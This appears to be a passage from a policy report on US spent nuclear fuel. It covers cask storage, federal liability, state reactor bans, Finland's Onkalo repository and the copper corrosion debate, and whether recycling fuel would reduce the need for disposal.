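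The main long-term worry about casks is corrosion. About 94% of American casks are welded canisters in vented concrete shells, and the air that cools them can carry salt, especially near the sea. Salt on a hot canister stays dry, but as the canister cools over the decades, the salt can absorb moisture from the air and form a brine. The brine can slowly crack stainless steel near the welds, where the metal is under stress. No American canister is known to have leaked this way, but the narrow gap between canister and concrete makes cracks hard to find and repair.

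A cracked canister would be harder to deal with at a closed plant. Eighteen American sites have no operating reactors, and all have emptied their pools. Workers there could put a damaged canister inside a larger sealed container, but repacking the fuel would require a new shielded building or a way to ship the canister elsewhere.

The NRC initially licensed casks for 20 years. It has approved extensions at 67 sites, many of them to a total of 60 years, and owners can apply for further extensions. Each renewal requires a plan for inspecting and managing aging parts. This is sensible, but it means a cask's safety in 2100 depends on someone still having the money and the duty to look after it.

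### The government's broken promise

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for disposing of commercial spent fuel. Plant owners signed contracts to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and DOE agreed to start collecting their fuel in 1998. It has never done so, because the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada was never built.

The fees went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which held about $51.4 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The department stopped charging the fee in 2014, after a federal court ruled that the department could not justify it without a credible plan for disposal. At the old rate, the reference plant would pay about $8 million a year.

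Reactor owners sued DOE for the cost of storing spent fuel that the department should have taken. Many have since settled and now send the government a claim each year (Morgan Lewis, *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories*, 2024). Taxpayers cover these payments through the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government, and no money comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund.

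The cost to the government has grown with the delay. Cawley (2009) told Congress that the government had paid $565 million and would owe more than $12 billion in total if DOE began collecting fuel by 2020. By the end of fiscal 2024, it had paid $11.1 billion and expected to pay at least $37.6 billion more, according to slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2025). A year later, the estimate of remaining payments had risen to $38.6 billion, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Today's Highlights & What to Know This Week*.

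These sums are large for taxpayers but small per unit of electricity. The 2024 figures add up to $48.7 billion. Even if all of that were for the 95,000 tons that already exist, it would be about $510,000 a ton. At that rate, the reference plant's 20 tons a year would cost about $10 million, or an eighth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which would not deter a company prepared to pay for new reactors.

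Under the 1982 act, the NRC may not license a reactor unless its owner has a disposal contract with DOE or is negotiating one in good faith. DOE could therefore block new reactors by refusing to negotiate, but it has kept signing contracts, on changed terms. Bowen and Ponangi argue that the new terms weaken DOE's obligation to take the fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says*. If so, owners of new reactors may have to pay for more of their own storage, and would presumably pass the cost on to customers such as data centers.

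### Private stores in Texas and New Mexico

Two companies offered to store the fuel until the government had somewhere to put it. In 2021 the NRC gave Interim Storage Partners a 40-year license for a site in Andrews County, Texas, and in 2023 it licensed a Holtec International site in New Mexico. Interim Storage Partners planned to expand its site in stages to hold 40,000 tons, more than 40% of the current national stock.

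Moving the fuel there looked feasible. Carriers have made more than 4,000 shipments of spent fuel in the United States since 1957 without a radiation injury, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Fast Facts on Used Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The opposition was mainly political. Officials in both states feared that a temporary store would become permanent without a repository, and both legislatures passed laws to keep the projects out.

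The state of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a landowner with oil interests nearby, also challenged the Texas license in court. According to Goldberg Segalla's *License to Store*, they argued that federal law allows interim storage only at reactors or federally owned sites. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and struck down the Texas license in 2023 and later the New Mexico one.

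In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Texas decision 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas*. Only a party to a licensing proceeding can ask a court to review the result, and neither challenger was one, according to Axios' *Supreme Court nixes Texas' challenge of nuclear waste license* (2025). Texas had only submitted comments, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to take part. Less than two weeks later, the Court disposed of the New Mexico case on similar grounds, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

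The ruling did not settle whether the NRC may license private storage sites. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that "history and precedent offer significant support" for the agency's view that it may. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the license unlawful in a dissent that two other justices joined, according to The Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage in Texas* (2025). Another law firm, Pillsbury, reads the majority opinion as a guide to rejecting future challenges. That reading seems right, though a challenger who was properly a party could still bring a challenge.

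Despite the legal victory, Holtec abandoned the New Mexico site in 2025 and said it would look for a more willing state. Interim Storage Partners had not built its facility by the end of that year. DOE is now trying to attract volunteers with a larger offer of campuses for several stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, and five states had advanced in the selection by July 2026 (Camacho, 2026, *5 states advance in Energy Department's high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program*).

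Private storage sites would mainly benefit closed plants, where the casks prevent owners and towns from reusing the land. A new reactor has its own pool and room for casks, so the failure of these projects does not stop it from opening.

### State bans

The lack of a repository limits new reactors most clearly through state law. Since the 1970s, 16 states have restricted new reactors in some way, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024), and many did so because of the waste. California's 1976 law, among the first, bars new plants until the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently.

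Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The Court agreed that a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But states have always decided whether they need a power plant and whether it is worth the cost, and California had given an economic reason for its law. It argued that without a place to send the waste, storage costs could rise unpredictably and reactors might have to close early. The decision allowed other states to pass similar bans, provided that they justified them on economic grounds.

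Several states have since repealed or eased these laws. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022. Illinois allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts in 2023 and lifted the rest of its ban in January 2026. New Jersey required an approved method of permanent disposal until April 2026, when it began accepting storage that meets NRC rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026).

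The table lists the states that still had broad restrictions after New Jersey's repeal. New York also has a ban, but it covers only part of Long Island and its surroundings.

| State | What a new reactor needs | Would a means of disposal be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California | A federally approved means of disposal | Yes |
| Connecticut | The same, except at the state's existing plant | Yes |
| Maine, Massachusetts, Oregon | A means of disposal and a statewide vote | No |
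| Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont | Approval by the legislature | No |
| Minnesota | Nothing would suffice; the ban is outright | No |

So a finished repository would, by itself, reopen only California and Connecticut to new reactors. Legislators can also lift a ban before a repository exists, as Illinois and New Jersey did, and California and Minnesota were considering doing so in April 2026.

New Jersey has lifted its ban on new reactors, but a lack of finance still stands in the way of building them. Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* that the site of the state's existing plants has room for at least one more large reactor. However, the state has a competitive electricity market, and its utilities can no longer rely on customers to cover the cost of a new plant. Few could carry the risk of a multibillion-dollar reactor alone.

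Companies can also avoid a ban by building in another state. A reactor in Pennsylvania can supply New Jersey, because both states belong to the same regional grid. The bans probably affect where companies build reactors more than how many they build. They matter most to a company that wants a reactor beside a data center in California or Oregon.

### The two-year pause in federal licensing

The federal government has once stopped issuing reactor licenses because of waste. US law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, including reactor licenses. The NRC relied on a general finding, called "waste confidence", instead of examining long-term storage separately for every plant. In the 2010 version, it concluded that a repository would be available "when necessary" and that fuel could stay safely in pools or casks for at least 60 years after a reactor's license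 ended.

New York and three other states challenged this finding, together with environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose land is next to the Minnesota plant. In June 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington threw it out. The court ruled that the NRC had not considered what would happen if no repository ever opened, had judged the risk of future pool leaks only by past leaks, and had dismissed pool fires as unlikely without properly examining their consequences.

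That August the NRC stopped issuing final reactor licenses and renewals that depended on the finding, though its staff kept reviewing applications. Two years later it completed a new environmental study, which covered storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century, and indefinitely. The study found that most effects of keeping fuel at reactor sites would be small in all three cases. The NRC adopted the results as its continued storage rule, resumed licensing in 2014 and no longer had to predict when a repository would open. The same court upheld the rule in 2016.

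The pause appears to have delayed licensing decisions more than power generation. The NRC had licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia four months before the ruling, so construction there continued. Plants with pending license renewals kept running because federal rules let them operate while the NRC decides. After the pause, the NRC licensed a new reactor in Michigan, Fermi 3, but its owner had no immediate plan to build it.

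The lack of a repository could hold up new reactors again, as it did during the pause. If a court rejected the continued storage rule, the NRC might have to stop licensing for another year or two, and the delay would do more damage now that companies are waiting to build. A court seems unlikely to reject the rule while the 2016 decision stands.

### Whether to make more waste

The moral argument against new reactors is that people who use the electricity get the benefit, while people not yet born will have to guard, repack and pay for the waste without having a say in the decision. This argument does not depend on casks being dangerous today. Some people in the industry partly agree with it. Manuel Camargo, who manages decommissioning at Southern California Edison, told Utility Dive that the generations who used the power should solve the waste problem. One can accept that and still favor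 new reactors, but only with a serious plan for disposal.

The usual reply is that storage is safe for as long as it is needed. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, relied on the storage record when she signed the repeal, and the Utah Office of Energy Development (2026) says that fuel can stay where it is "for the foreseeable future". Waiting also gives the fuel time to cool, so it needs less space underground. The country already needs a repository for its existing 95,000 tons, and twenty reference plants would make that repository larger. If companies burn gas instead, they leave future generations with carbon dioxide that nobody is storing.

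The reply is convincing for the next several decades but much less so for the indefinite future. In its study for the continued storage rule, the NRC assumed that people would keep guarding the fuel and would move it into new casks about once a century. That depends on future governments and budgets, and DOE is already 28 years late in collecting the fuel. Each new reactor also adds to the amount of fuel that will eventually need disposal. The AI-related plans would add a modest amount, but the Trump administration wants to add some 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity over two decades. If the new reactors were like the reference plant, each year they would discharge another 6,000 tons of spent fuel, three times what the country produces now, and fill about 470 more casks.

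## How does permanent disposal work, and who has achieved it?

A deep geological repository should hold spent fuel permanently, without guards, repairs or electricity. No country has put spent fuel in one yet, but Finland is close. On October 22, 2026, its government licensed a repository called Onkalo, and the company that built it is now finishing its tests. Sweden is building a repository of the same design, France is reviewing an application, and the United States gave up on its only site in 2010.

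### The barriers at Onkalo

Onkalo lies about 430 meters below the island of Olkiluoto, in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. Posiva, owned by Finland's two reactor operators, TVO and Fortum, built it to a Swedish design called KBS-3. Sweden's government adopted the design as its reference method in 1984, according to *Copper behavior in geological nuclear waste disposal* (Hänninen, Forsström and Yagodzinskyy, 2020).

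After burial, groundwater is almost the only thing that can carry radioactive atoms from the fuel to the surface. The barriers therefore keep water away from the fuel and, if water gets in, slow the movement of whatever dissolves.

The fuel itself is one of the barriers, since uranium oxide hardly dissolves in oxygen-free water. But some of the iodine and cesium has collected in the gaps around the fuel pellets and would wash out soon after water reached them.

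Each canister holds twelve fuel assemblies in a cast-iron insert that gives the canister strength. In Sweden, groundwater and swelling clay put up to about 14 megapascals of pressure on a canister, the same as 1,400 meters under the sea. A thick ice sheet could add to this in a future ice age, so the insert has to withstand around 50 megapascals, according to Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*. A copper shell 5 centimeters thick surrounds the insert. It adds little strength but should corrode very slowly, though researchers in Sweden have argued about the rate for years.

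Posiva will lower each canister into a hole in the tunnel floor, 8.4 meters deep and 1.75 meters wide, and pack bentonite around it. This clay swells when wet and closes any gaps. According to *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson, 2016), a pressure difference that would drive water several meters a day through sand must move it less than a tenth of a millimeter a year through the clay in the Swedish version. Dissolved substances can then cross only by diffusion, which is extremely slow.

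The clay's density also has to stay between 1,950 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic meter. Microbes that produce corrosive sulfide could live in much looser clay, while denser clay would be too stiff to cushion the canister if the rock moved.

The rock keeps the repository away from people, weather and glaciers. It lets little water through, and its minerals use up oxygen. A canister can survive a shift of 5 centimeters along a fracture that crosses its hole, but large fractures could shift farther, so engineers try to avoid placing holes across them. When a tunnel is full, Posiva will fill it with swelling clay and close it with a plug of steel-reinforced concrete.

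The barriers in such a design are only partly independent, so if one fails, the others may not hold. When SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, modeled corrosion at its site, the rock reduced the dose by a factor of only about three in the central case. The canisters most likely to fail were where water flowed most easily, and the rock there was also the least effective at holding back radioactive material.

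### How a safety case covers 100,000 years

Nobody can test a repository for 100,000 years, so the developer has to submit a safety case. The *Regulation on the Safety of Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018), issued by Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, defines this as the documentation showing that a repository will meet the long-term safety requirements.

The developer sets a measurable target for each barrier, such as a swelling pressure of at least 1 megapascal for the clay. Its engineers then look for ways a barrier could miss its target, such as the clay freezing, changing chemically or washing away, or an earthquake cutting through a canister. For each scenario, they calculate how many canisters would fail and when, how much radioactive material would escape, and what dose the most exposed people would receive. They often assume the worst where they are unsure.

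STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) explains that Finland limits both doses and releases. For at least several thousand years, the most exposed people must receive less than 0.1 millisieverts a year, about 4% of what an average person gets from natural sources. The calculation assumes a family or small village that lives off the land near the repository, with a shallow well and a small lake.

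Nobody can predict how people will live after that, so the later limits apply to the amount of each isotope that reaches the surface environment. The limit is 0.1 gigabecquerels a year for iodine-129, or about 15 grams, and about 13 milligrams a year for plutonium-239. If several isotopes escape together, the developer divides the amount of each by its limit, and the results must add up to less than one.

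The developer also has to consider unlikely events, such as the possibility that people will forget the repository and drill into a canister. It must assume this could happen as early as 200 years after closure.

STUK expects the engineered barriers to limit releases effectively for at least about 10,000 years, and the repository as a whole is meant to isolate the fuel for at least 100,000. Posiva told AFP that by then the fuel will be about as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Swedish rules require an assessment covering a million years. They cap the annual risk of harm to the most exposed people at one in a million, corresponding to a dose of about 1% of natural background radiation.

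A safety case can allow for some leaks if they are late and small enough. Smith, Nordman and colleagues (2008), in *Radionuclide transport report*, studied a variant of the Olkiluoto repository with horizontal canisters. They expected most canisters to last a million years but could not rule out one or more failures. In Sweden, SKB's estimated average doses were at most a tenth of the level that corresponds to the risk limit in every case for which it calculated probabilities.

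These are models run by companies that want a license. The main check is the work of Finland's regulator, STUK. It and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on Onkalo since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

### What the license allows, and what must still happen

Posiva applied for the operating license in December 2021. The responsible ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 but got it only in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that STUK attributed the delay to deficient documents, Posiva's changes to the plant, and uncertainties in the safety case whose effects still needed analysis. STUK eventually found that the repository met the safety requirements. Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case within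 ten years.

The license runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tons of spent fuel from Finland's five reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). That fuel will fill about 3,300 canisters, and Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year. The company expects to continue burying fuel until the 2120s, so it will need another license. After Posiva closes the repository, the Finnish state will become responsible for the fuel.

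Posiva cannot bury fuel until it finishes testing the equipment and STUK inspects the facility. Posiva (2026) reports that in a trial run its workers sealed four full-size canisters containing non-radioactive copies of fuel assemblies. In August 2026 they bored the first hole meant for real fuel. The company had hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, but when it received the license it gave no start date. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the start date. In Posiva's *Environmental Impact Assessment Report* (2008), the planned start date was 2020.

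### How many reactors one repository can serve

The license figures give Onkalo's capacity:

6,500 tons ÷ 3,300 canisters ≈ 1.97 tons per canister

1.97 tons × 60 canisters a year ≈ 118 tons a year

The reference plant discharges about 20 tons of spent fuel a year, so Onkalo could take the fuel from about six such plants. Twenty plants would fill about 200 canisters a year, more than three times Onkalo's maximum. At that maximum rate, disposing of the 95,000 tons of spent fuel now in the United States would take about 800 years.

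Onkalo is slow because Finland has only five reactors. A larger repository could have more tunnels and more packaging lines, and DOE planned to bury 3,000 tons a year at Yucca Mountain. American reactors discharge about 2,000 tons a year, so the backlog would shrink by only 1,000 tons a year and take 95 years to clear. If all twenty new reference plants were in the United States, it would shrink by 600 tons a year and take almost 160 years. With the 300 gigawatts of new reactors that the Trump administration wants, the backlog would grow by about 5,000 tons a year.

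Cost is less of a problem. AFP reports an estimated cost of $1.16 billion for the Onkalo site, or about $180,000 per ton of fuel. The reference plant's share would be $3.6 million a year, less than 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running the repository for a century will cost several times as much as building it, but even five times the site's cost would be less than 0.25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The dispute over copper

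KBS-3 depends most on the copper shell, because nothing escapes from a canister while the shell is intact. Its designers chose copper because they believed it hardly reacts with oxygen-free water.

According to standard chemistry, copper in such water forms a little copper oxide and hydrogen gas, and the reaction stops when the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a billionth of an atmosphere. In 2007 Szakálos and other researchers, mostly from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported far more hydrogen in their experiments. They suggested that the copper was forming a different compound and that the reaction would continue up to about a thousandth of an atmosphere. If they were right, canisters might fail much sooner than SKB expected.

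Other laboratories have tried and failed to isolate this compound. Strömberg and colleagues of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) argue that the reaction would hardly matter even if it occurred. It can continue only if hydrogen escapes, and hydrogen moves very slowly through the clay and rock.

In a test at an underground laboratory at Äspö in southern Sweden, SKB buried heated copper in bentonite. Critics took the corrosion it found after 20 years as evidence for the disputed reaction with water. SSM pointed out that similar tests had produced about as much corrosion after only a few years, which suggests that trapped oxygen caused most of the corrosion early and then ran out. However, one part of the 20-year test contained fairly convincing evidence that sulfide had begun to corrode the copper.

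Both sides agree that sulfide, which occurs in groundwater and can also come from microbes, corrodes copper. It would have to remove an average of 50 nanometers a year to corrode evenly through 5 centimeters of copper in a million years. Critics worry that it could break through much sooner by forming deep pits or cracks in a few places.

The evidence on pits is mixed. SKB first claimed that sulfide would leave only a porous film on the copper, which would keep the corrosion even. An experiment that SSM commissioned showed that a denser film could form, even at fairly low sulfide levels, and pits can start where such a film breaks. But the pits appeared only in pure copper, not in copper with a little added phosphorus, which the canisters will use. Nobody knows why the two behaved differently. Researchers have seen signs of cracking only at sulfide concentrations at least 100 times those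 measured in the groundwater at Forsmark, the Swedish site.

In January 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB could resolve the uncertainties about the canister. SSM recommended approval on the same day. SKB submitted more research, SSM reviewed it and kept to its recommendation, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

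SSM had also calculated the outcomes of pessimistic scenarios. If the clay had largely eroded from every hole and sulfide stayed at the top of the measured range, only a handful of the 6,000 canisters would fail within a million years. If every canister had already failed when the repository closed, the most exposed people would receive up to about 1 millisievert a year. That is similar to natural background radiation but about 100 times the level that Swedish rules allow.

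SSM's position is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly how copper corrodes. Corrosion can go no faster than groundwater brings sulfide to the canister or carries hydrogen away. But the position relies on groundwater staying roughly as it is for a very long time. The unexplained pitting result is also a good reason to keep testing, since Finland is about to use the same kind of canister.

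### Sweden, France and the United States

Onkalo is the first deep geological repository with a license to dispose of spent fuel. News reports often call it the world's first deep geological repository, but one for American military waste opened in 1999.

| Repository | Rock | Waste | Search began | Site chosen | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onkalo, Finland | Crystalline bedrock | Spent fuel | 1983 | 1999 | Licensed, no fuel buried yet |
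| Forsmark, Sweden | Crystalline bedrock | Spent fuel | Late 1970s | 2009 | Under construction |
| Cigéo, France | Clay | Reprocessing waste and long-lived intermediate-level waste | 1991 | 1998, for a laboratory | License application under review |
| Yucca Mountain, US | Volcanic tuff | Spent fuel and military high-level waste | 1982 | 1987 | Abandoned |
| WIPP, US | Salt | Military waste containing plutonium | 1970s | 1979 | Open since 1999 |

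SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025 and expects to start disposal there in the late 2030s. The site should eventually hold about 12,000 tons of spent fuel in 6,000 canisters.

France reprocesses most of its spent fuel, so its planned repository, Cigéo, would mainly hold the residue sealed in glass, along with other long-lived waste. Its tunnels would be about 500 meters down in a thick layer of clay near the village of Bure, in northeastern France. The clay is the main barrier, so the design uses steel containers instead of copper ones. By law, operators must be able to retrieve the waste for at least a century. The national waste agency, Andra, applied for a construction license in January 2023. In 2025 it estimated the total cost at €26 billion to €37.5 billion. It does not expect to bury any waste until about 2050.

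The United States started at about the same time as Finland. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required DOE to compare several sites and provided for two repositories, so that no single region would have to take all the waste. It also barred the first repository from holding more than 70,000 tons until a second one opened. In 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain, over Nevada's objections, but it kept the 70,000-ton cap.

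DOE reserved about 63,000 of the 70,000 tons for commercial fuel. Even if Yucca Mountain opened, about 32,000 tons of the existing stock and all fuel from new reactors would still have no disposal site. The limit is set by law, and DOE's own studies found that the site could physically hold several times as much.

Nevada also had technical objections. The tunnels would lie above the water table, where there is oxygen, so the fuel would dissolve more easily than in Finland's deep rock. To address this, DOE planned to use canisters of a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy and put titanium shields over them to keep off dripping water. In 2015 the NRC's staff concluded that the design met nearly all the requirements, but that DOE lacked the necessary land and water rights. By then the project had been halted for several years. The Obama administration had moved to withdraw the license application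 in 2010, and Congress had stopped funding the project, after the country had spent about $15 billion on it.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad, New Mexico, already disposes of radioactive waste permanently in a bed of salt about 650 meters underground. It takes tools, clothing, sludge and other waste contaminated with plutonium during weapons work. The salt slowly creeps inward and will eventually close around the drums. By law, WIPP cannot take spent fuel or high-level waste.

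WIPP's worst accident happened on February 14, 2014, when a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter instead of the usual mineral kind, and the mixture heated up until the drum's lid failed. The ventilation system filtered most of the escaping material, but a little plutonium and americium reached the surface. About 20 workers received small doses, and the plant stopped taking waste for almost three years. Spent fuel is a solid ceramic and could not react in this way. But the accident shows that a careless decision at another site can close a repository, which matters more if a country has only one.

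### How long it takes

Finland took 43 years to go from starting its search to issuing an operating license, including 27 years after it chose the site. Sweden took about 45 years to approve construction. WIPP took about 25 years to open, although its waste gives off much less heat than spent fuel.

If the United States began a new search in 2027 and moved as fast as Finland, it would license a repository around 2070. Reactors built for data centers in the early 2030s would then be nearly 40 years old. Their operators would need to store several decades' worth of spent fuel at the reactors or elsewhere.

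### Boreholes

The main alternative is to put the waste in deep, narrow holes. In the best-known version, a crew drills about 5 kilometers into crystalline rock, stacks canisters in the lowest 2 kilometers and seals the rest with clay and cement. Water at that depth is often very salty and dense, so it tends to stay below the fresh water. Even if the canisters failed, the radioactive material would have to travel through 3 kilometers of rock to reach the surface.

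If each canister held one fuel assembly and took up 5 meters, each hole would fit 400 assemblies. The reference plant discharges 48 assemblies a year, so it would fill a hole about every eight years. The current American stock would need more than 500 holes, but a country with only a few reactors could drill a few holes instead of building a mine.

Drilling the holes is difficult because each would have to be about 43 centimeters wide at the bottom, much wider than most oil and gas wells at that depth. A canister could also get stuck on the way down, and engineers could not easily inspect the seals or retrieve the waste.

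DOE planned a full-depth test without radioactive waste, but residents of the proposed areas in North and South Dakota objected, fearing that real waste would follow. The department canceled the test in 2017. In 2019 Deep Isolation lowered an empty canister into an existing hole in Texas, pushed it into a horizontal section about 600 meters down and pulled it out again. This showed that a crew can place and retrieve a small canister at that much shallower depth. Nobody has put spent fuel in a deep borehole or tested a full-width hole at 5 kilometers, so boreholes are unlikely to be ready before a mined repository.

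### Consent, money and continuity

The way Finland made its decisions probably mattered more than its rock, since many other countries with rock well suited to a repository have failed to build one.

Finnish law lets a town refuse a repository. Posiva chose Olkiluoto in 1999, and the municipality of Eurajoki agreed in 2000, according to *The Finnish solution to final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*. Its residents already knew the industry from the town's two reactors and benefited from the taxes on them. Finland also bans imports of nuclear waste, so they did not have to fear receiving waste from other countries. Parliament approved the project in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

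Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that TVO and Fortum pay for disposal through a state fund separate from the government's budget and remain responsible for the repository's finances. DOE, by contrast, can spend the Nuclear Waste Fund only if Congress appropriates the money each year. Finland has also largely kept to one plan. In 1983 the government set a schedule for choosing a site by 2000 and starting disposal around 2020, and no later government abandoned it.

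Sweden gave towns a veto too, and two that already had nuclear facilities competed for the repository. In Canada, a township in northwestern Ontario and a nearby First Nation both agreed in 2024 to host one. Carlsbad, whose potash mines were in decline, campaigned for WIPP. Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants, never agreed to take waste from other states' plants.

Local consent is not always enough. In 2013 two English boroughs wanted to continue the search for a site in their area, but Cumbria, the county they belonged to, stopped it. Holtec's storage project in New Mexico had local support but failed because the state opposed it. Finland and Sweden have no state governments that could have blocked a site. DOE's current search for volunteers sensibly starts with the states, but Congress would still have to act because the 1987 law allows DOE to develop a repository only at Yucca Mountain.

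## Would recycling spent fuel reduce the problem?

Recycling spent fuel would save some uranium, but it would not remove the need for a repository. France has recycled fuel on a large scale for decades, while the only commercial plant to do so in the United States closed in 1972. DOE now wants to resume recycling, and in December 2026 it chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma for talks about hosting sites that would recycle spent fuel and might also dispose of it.

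### Separation with acid

Reprocessing separates spent fuel into uranium (about 95%), plutonium (1%) and fission products (4%) so that a reactor can reuse some of the uranium and plutonium. Commercial plants use an American method called PUREX. The largest, at La Hague in Normandy, processes about 1,100 tons a year and has handled around three-quarters of all the light-water reactor fuel ever reprocessed, according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023).

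The fuel first cools in La Hague's pools for at least five years. Machines behind thick shielding then chop the rods into short pieces and drop them into hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel but not the metal tubes. The plant mixes the acid with an oily solvent that binds to uranium and plutonium and leaves nearly all the fission products behind. The oil and acid then separate, and the oil carries the uranium and plutonium with it. Another chemical changes the charge of the plutonium, so it moves into fresh acid while the uranium stays in the oil. A weaker acid then washes out the uranium.

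The plutonium becomes an oxide powder, which a second French plant blends with depleted uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX). Some light-water reactors can burn MOX in place of part of their usual fuel. Workers at La Hague melt the fission products, along with americium and other heavy elements, into glass at about 1,150°C and pour the glass into steel canisters. They also crush the leftover tubes into blocks. France plans to bury the glass and the blocks.

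### Separation with electricity

Several American companies prefer an electrochemical method, also called pyroprocessing. Operators lower a basket of chopped metal fuel into molten chloride salts at about 500°C. When they pass a current through the salt, the uranium dissolves out of the fuel and collects as metal on an electrode. A second electrode collects the plutonium together with americium, some uranium and traces of fission products. Cesium and strontium stay in the salt, which eventually becomes waste. Spent fuel from light-water reactors is an oxide, so operators must first convert it to metal.

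The Good Energy Collective, a group that supports nuclear power, says the product is too impure for today's reactors but suits fast reactors. It also says the method is simpler and cheaper than PUREX, but this is hard to confirm because nobody has run a commercial plant. Idaho National Laboratory has used the method since 1996, but only on the fuel of one experimental reactor, which amounts to only about 25 tons.

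### What happens to 20 tons

The table shows what a PUREX plant would recover from one year's spent fuel from the reference plant.

| Material | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 19 tons | Storage, or enrichment for new fuel |
| Plutonium | 0.2 tons | MOX fuel |
| Fission products | 0.8 tons | Glass, then a repository |

A few tens of kilograms of americium and similar elements would go into the glass too. The 20 tons also leaves out about 6 tons of metal tubes and fittings, most of which would need deep burial.

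MOX fuel usually contains 8–10% plutonium, so at 9% the plant's plutonium would make

0.2 tons ÷ 0.09 ≈ 2.2 tons of MOX fuel.

The uranium is harder to reuse. It contains perhaps 0.8% uranium-235, slightly more than natural uranium, but also uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons. To compensate, the new fuel needs about 5% uranium-235 instead of 4.5%. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.25% in the remainder, each ton of fuel takes

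(5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.8 − 0.25) ≈ 8.6 tons of recovered uranium,

and the 19 tons would make about 2.2 tons of fuel. Together, the two kinds of recycled fuel would meet about 22% of the reference plant's yearly needs. The National Academies give a similar figure, a saving in natural uranium of up to about 20%.

Only about 2.4 of the original 20 tons would go back into a reactor in this cycle, although supporters often call spent fuel 95% or more recyclable. Nearly 17 tons would become depleted uranium. In practice, even less is reused, because new uranium is usually cheaper and most countries with recovered uranium store it.

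France also recycles its plutonium only once. Each pass through a light-water reactor leaves a larger share of plutonium isotopes that slow neutrons rarely split, so the next batch of fuel needs more plutonium. When plutonium makes up more than about 12% of the fuel, the reactor becomes harder to control safely. France therefore stores its spent MOX for future use in fast reactors, which it has repeatedly put off building.

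### Why the repository shrinks less than the waste

A repository's size depends mostly on heat, and taking out the uranium removes 95% of the spent fuel's mass but almost none of its heat. Cesium-137 and strontium-90, which give off most of the heat in the first hundred years, end up in the glass that holds the recycling waste. A country could let the glass cool at the surface before burying it, but it could do the same with unprocessed spent fuel.

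Plutonium helps to heat the waste in later centuries, so removing it would reduce the area needed for disposal if reactors then destroyed it. Burning it once as MOX is not enough. Spent MOX contains more americium and similar elements than ordinary spent fuel and cools more slowly, so it would need more space per ton if France ever buried it.

Recycling has even less effect on the long-term dose, because it does not destroy iodine-129 and the other fission products that move easily in groundwater. La Hague keeps most of its iodine-129 out of the future repository by discharging it into the English Channel, which dilutes it. American limits on such releases have long been far stricter, so a plant in the United States would probably have to capture the iodine and bury it.

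### The National Academies study

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to compare ways of using and disposing of nuclear fuel. Their committee finished most of its work in 2022 and recommended that the United States keep planning to bury spent fuel without recycling it. It concluded that recycling fuel once for use in existing reactors would add cost and bring "no significant benefits", given cheap uranium and enrichment.

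The committee took fast reactors more seriously, because they could in principle destroy plutonium and americium over many passes. But no country has yet done this at full scale. Replacing the present American system with new reactors and fuel plants would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the full benefit would take somewhere between many decades and more than a century of continuous recycling (National Academies). Even then, the fission products would need a repository. The committee supported continued research but expected advanced reactors to do "little, if anything" to reduce the need for waste disposal (National Academies).

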